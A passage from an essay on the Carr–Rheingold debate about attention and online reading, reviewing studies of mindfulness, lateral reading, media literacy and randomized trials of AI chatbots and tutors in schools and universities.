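Rheingold's reply to Carr works only if people can learn the skills he describes, and the evidence for attention is mixed. *Short-Term Mindfulness Intervention Reduces the Negative Attentional Effects Associated with Heavy Media Multitasking* (Gorman and Green, 2016) found that people did better on attention tests after a few minutes of counting their breaths, and that heavy multitaskers gained the most. Rheingold began his courses with a similar exercise, 60 seconds with eyes closed, but the study showed only an immediate benefit. In *Mindfulness Training Improves Working Memory Capacity and GRE Performance While Reducing Mind Wandering* (Mrazek, Franklin, Phillips and colleagues, 2013), 48 students took two weeks of classes in either mindfulness or nutrition. The mindfulness group improved on a reading comprehension test and reported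 less mind-wandering.

Larger programs may not do as well. In the MYRIAD trial, Kuyken, Ball, Crane and colleagues (2022) tested mindfulness lessons with more than 8,000 pupils in 84 British schools and found no benefit for mental health over ordinary teaching. They mainly measured well-being and the risk of depression, so the trial didn't directly test Rheingold's idea. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what helps a few dozen volunteers will help a whole school system.

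Lessons in checking sources have a better record. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and were misled by a polished design or an official-sounding name. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time. Their browsing would look, in a server log, much like the hopping between sources that worried Carr in 2008.

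Teenagers can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. Wineburg, Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, studied 499 high-school students and found that those who had six lessons in the method improved more at judging websites than those who had their usual classes. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, pooled 49 experiments on a wider range of lessons and found a moderate average benefit, about 0.6 of a standard deviation.

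But Rheingold also said that the outcome depends on how many people know these things, and in the United States few teenagers seemed to. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith, Wineburg and colleagues (2021) gave 3,446 high-school students a live internet connection and asked them to evaluate a website about climate change. About 96 percent did not consider that the site's ties to the fossil fuel industry might affect its credibility. The evidence is also strongest for checking sources, the skill Carr objected to least. He was worried about people who cannot finish a book, and learning to check sources won't help them much with that.

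### From private reading to public life

Carr has since turned from individual minds to society. He wrote on his blog, Rough Type, when introducing *Superbloom* (2025), that *The Shallows* had told only part of the story, because social media had barely reached a mass audience when he was finishing it. In the new book, he argues that easier communication can make people understand one another less, an idea he takes from the Canadian scholar Harold Innis.

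This makes individual discipline look even weaker, since a person who manages her own attention perfectly still has to live with neighbors and voters who don't. It also brings Carr closer to Rheingold's point about how many people know how to use a medium, though Carr expects less from teaching them. In an excerpt from the book, Carr (2025) describes a small group of scholars and programmers who want to rebuild social media with deliberate obstacles, which they call frictional design. He considers them the boldest of the would-be reformers. Rheingold also wanted people to redesign their tools, but Carr expects the next wave of inventions, including better chatbots and more immersive virtual worlds, to make matters worse.

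Carr believes that events have proved him right. He told Pullen, in *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, that the trends he described had accelerated and that people were now less able to control their attention. He also objected to journalists' rule of preferring surveys and experiments to anecdotes, because he thinks people's experiences often teach more. He had been more cautious about anecdotes in 2008. Experiments since then support him much more on distraction than on lasting change.

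His newest worry is AI summaries. He told Pullen that people who get used to them come to believe the originals aren't worth their time and gradually lose the ability to read them.

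## Do AI chatbots strengthen or weaken their users' thinking?

Rheingold has been more hopeful than Carr about what AI can do for at least some people. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, he told Dawson in an interview for *Howard Rheingold on human cooperation* that he thought large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, could become the "symbiotic thinking partners" Licklider had described. A writer could train one on their own material and then, as he put it, "jam with yourself".

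Rheingold had once taught a seminar on cooperation, so he tested ChatGPT by asking it for the main arguments about how human altruism evolved. Three seconds later he had an answer that he judged correct and exhaustive. He could judge it because he had already studied the subject, which someone asking the same question to learn about altruism can't do. Rheingold also mentioned a lawyer who got into trouble for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

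He expected only fairly well-educated people who would take the time to train themselves to benefit. He also had a strong intuition that language models were doing more to aid disinformation and targeted propaganda than to help people cope with them. He thought engineers were unlikely to build guardrails against false answers, because the models learn from everything people put online. He therefore thought somebody would have to teach people to deal with the falsehoods.

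In *Net Smart*, his other 2012 book, Rheingold had concluded that whether the net is good for people depends on what they know. He later called that "probably a bit too optimistic". People were filling the web with garbage, and he still didn't see high schools teaching students how to avoid being fooled when they search.

In February 2025 Rheingold talked about attention, art and online life with the podcaster Michael Garfield, but the chapter list of Garfield's *Howard Rheingold on Lucid Life Online* has nothing specifically on chatbots. Rheingold's 2023 remarks are therefore the best guide to his view, and he made them before researchers had run the experiments that could test it.

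### Handing over the reasoning

A chatbot can read pages, notice where they disagree and put the result into words, all of which a search engine leaves to the user. The experiments on saved trivia and folders tested memory for facts, and a student loses little by forgetting the size of an ostrich's eye. Licklider wanted people to form the hypotheses and do the judging themselves, but a student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot can hand over both.

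A chatbot's answer also takes more work to check than a website. Fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website by finding out who is behind it. A chatbot may link to its sources, but no person wrote the answer itself, so the reader has to check each claim.

In *Remarks on AI from NZ* (May 2025), the novelist Neal Stephenson expressed the worry that chatbots weaken thinking with a line he credited to McLuhan, that every augmentation is also an amputation. He had first heard it from a Stanford computer scientist twenty years earlier. Stephenson feared a generation like the Eloi, the feeble people in H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine* who depend on machines they don't understand. His evidence was that teachers were telling one another that students used ChatGPT for everything and learned nothing. He proposed supervised, handwritten exams.

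A month later, in *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, Stephenson attributed the damage to AI solving problems before people get the chance to fail at them. He thought people become self-reliant by trying difficult things and sometimes failing. He saw no reason in principle why developers couldn't build AI to teach self-reliance instead. He had imagined something like it in his novel *The Diamond Age*, where an interactive book gives one girl nearly superhuman abilities while two others lose interest in it.

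"Amputation" describes an adult who lets a skill lapse better than a student who never acquires it. Nearly all the experiments so far have been on students, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots affect a lawyer or an engineer who already knows the work.

### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest evidence for Stephenson's worry comes from a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand mathematics students different kinds of help with practice problems. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. The rest had a guarded version, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reported that the experiment ran for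 four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot earned grades 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the guarded one earned grades 127 percent higher. The researchers then gave an exam without the chatbots to measure unaided ability. Students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The researchers concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

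The guarded version largely removed the harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper on a campus tutor, warns against taking this to mean that students could do more on their own. The guarded version more than doubled practice grades, yet it left students about where a textbook would have. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have greatly overestimated how much it helped.

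*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar, milder result from a university course on mathematical proof. Researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to AI support and made 78 others wait. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for their earlier work. This gain didn't carry over to a midterm taken without AI, where the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52. That difference is small enough to be chance, so there was no clear harm either.

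### The essay experiment

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment that drew a great deal of attention. In three sessions, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools, while EEG caps recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote from their own essays.

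Those results describe people's brain activity during aided work and their memory of it afterwards, not how well they can write alone. The researchers came closer to testing that in a fourth session, when 18 participants switched conditions. When people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, their brain connectivity, which doesn't measure the quality of their writing, rose but stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start.

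Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the study, was more careful than many people who shared it, saying in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can mean that someone is thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. The neuroscientist Adam Green noted in the same article that participants in the fourth session were writing about a topic they had already covered, which may use the brain differently.

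Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the original study needed about 159 participants. The original team had run up to 1,000 separate analyses without making clear how they corrected for so many, and they reported one of the fourth-session quoting results in opposite directions in two parts of the paper. These problems make the brain findings weak evidence.

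One of the critics' objections is less convincing. They took the fact that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools as evidence against the idea that relying on a tool builds up a "cognitive debt". But the search group still had to compose their own sentences. If people remember an essay because they composed it, using a search engine should do little harm to their recall and using a chatbot should do more, which matches the quoting results.

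### Trials of AI tutors

A company that wants its chatbot in schools can build it to teach. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by researchers from Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. By Google's automated count, 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2 percent contained solutions.

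An outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. This is a gain in unaided ability, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice this estimate.

The longest trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), was less encouraging. It followed struggling mathematics students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some grades used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software. Students in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 of a standard deviation more in a school year than the others on the district's regular tests, which also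 measured unaided ability.

Going by earlier research, Khan Academy without any AI would produce about the same result. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Philip Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way.

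A larger trial, published in November 2026, had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Some classes got their tools at once and others a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed AI characters. Across 7,200 students, those in classes with the tools scored 0.32 of a standard deviation higher on exams without AI than those in classes still waiting. These were typically the supervised pen-and-paper exams that Stephenson recommends.

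Two more recent trials favor AI tutors. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The researchers set up each AI tutor with just two prompts. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of about a third of a standard deviation for British teenagers revising science. But nearly a third of the students never took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the group without the tutor, which makes that figure somewhat less reliable.

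### Design, supervision and training

Rheingold argued that the tool is only part of the system, and these results mostly fit that view. Chatbots built on similar technology have lowered exam scores in one setting and raised them in another. It is harder to say which part of the system made the difference.

The Turkish experiment is the best evidence on design because it tested two versions of the same model in the same school. But the guarded version differed in both its hints and its input from teachers, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Its guardrails were also meant to keep students from getting complete answers too easily, whereas the ones Rheingold doubted were meant to stop a chatbot from giving false answers.

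Restricting how students use an AI tutor doesn't always help them learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam, some of them with an AI tutor. Those with the tutor did better by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read on their own first, by 0.21 standard deviations. University students with an exam to pass may be more inclined to use a tutor for learning than teenagers in a practice session, but nobody has tested that explanation by giving both groups the same tool.

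Supervision could explain much of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, the lessons consisted of talking to Gemini. Teachers introduced each lesson, put pupils in pairs at one device, helped those who were stuck, and led a discussion afterwards. In Tennessee a teacher was present too, but students decided whether to ask Khanmigo anything. The two trials also differed in country, pupils, chatbot and ordinary teaching, so the comparison is only suggestive. Google did not test Gemini without the teacher-led lessons, and in its report it describes the program as an integrated approach, not a technological fix.

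Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, came nearer to a direct test. They combined an AI tutor with a rule that students had to keep practicing until they got three answers right in a row. The rule alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Adding the tutor produced the most promising results, though only by a small margin and mainly on material the students had already practiced.

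Li and colleagues credit the university trial's results to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because it compared the instructors' tools with waiting a term, not with a standard tutor designed by someone else. The trial was also too small to show which of the many designs worked.

These trials provide the least evidence about training, which was Rheingold's main concern. In Sierra Leone, the teachers of both groups took the same one-day course, so comparing the groups can't show its effect. None of the trials described here randomly assigned some students to be taught how to use a chatbot well and others to work it out themselves.

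*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with generative AI, found that neither more years at university nor more experience with AI automatically made students use it responsibly. It also suggests, but doesn't establish, that students who delegate their thinking to AI may lose the skills they need to notice when they are delegating too much. If they do, lessons in using chatbots would have to come early.

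Pupils in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained more from Gemini, roughly as Rheingold expected when he said these tools would suit the well educated. He suggested that an entrepreneur or a dedicated educator should build tools that teach people to use them and to recognize when they are being fooled. Khan Academy has since redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice. Students no longer have to decide to ask for help, but they still have to learn what to ask.
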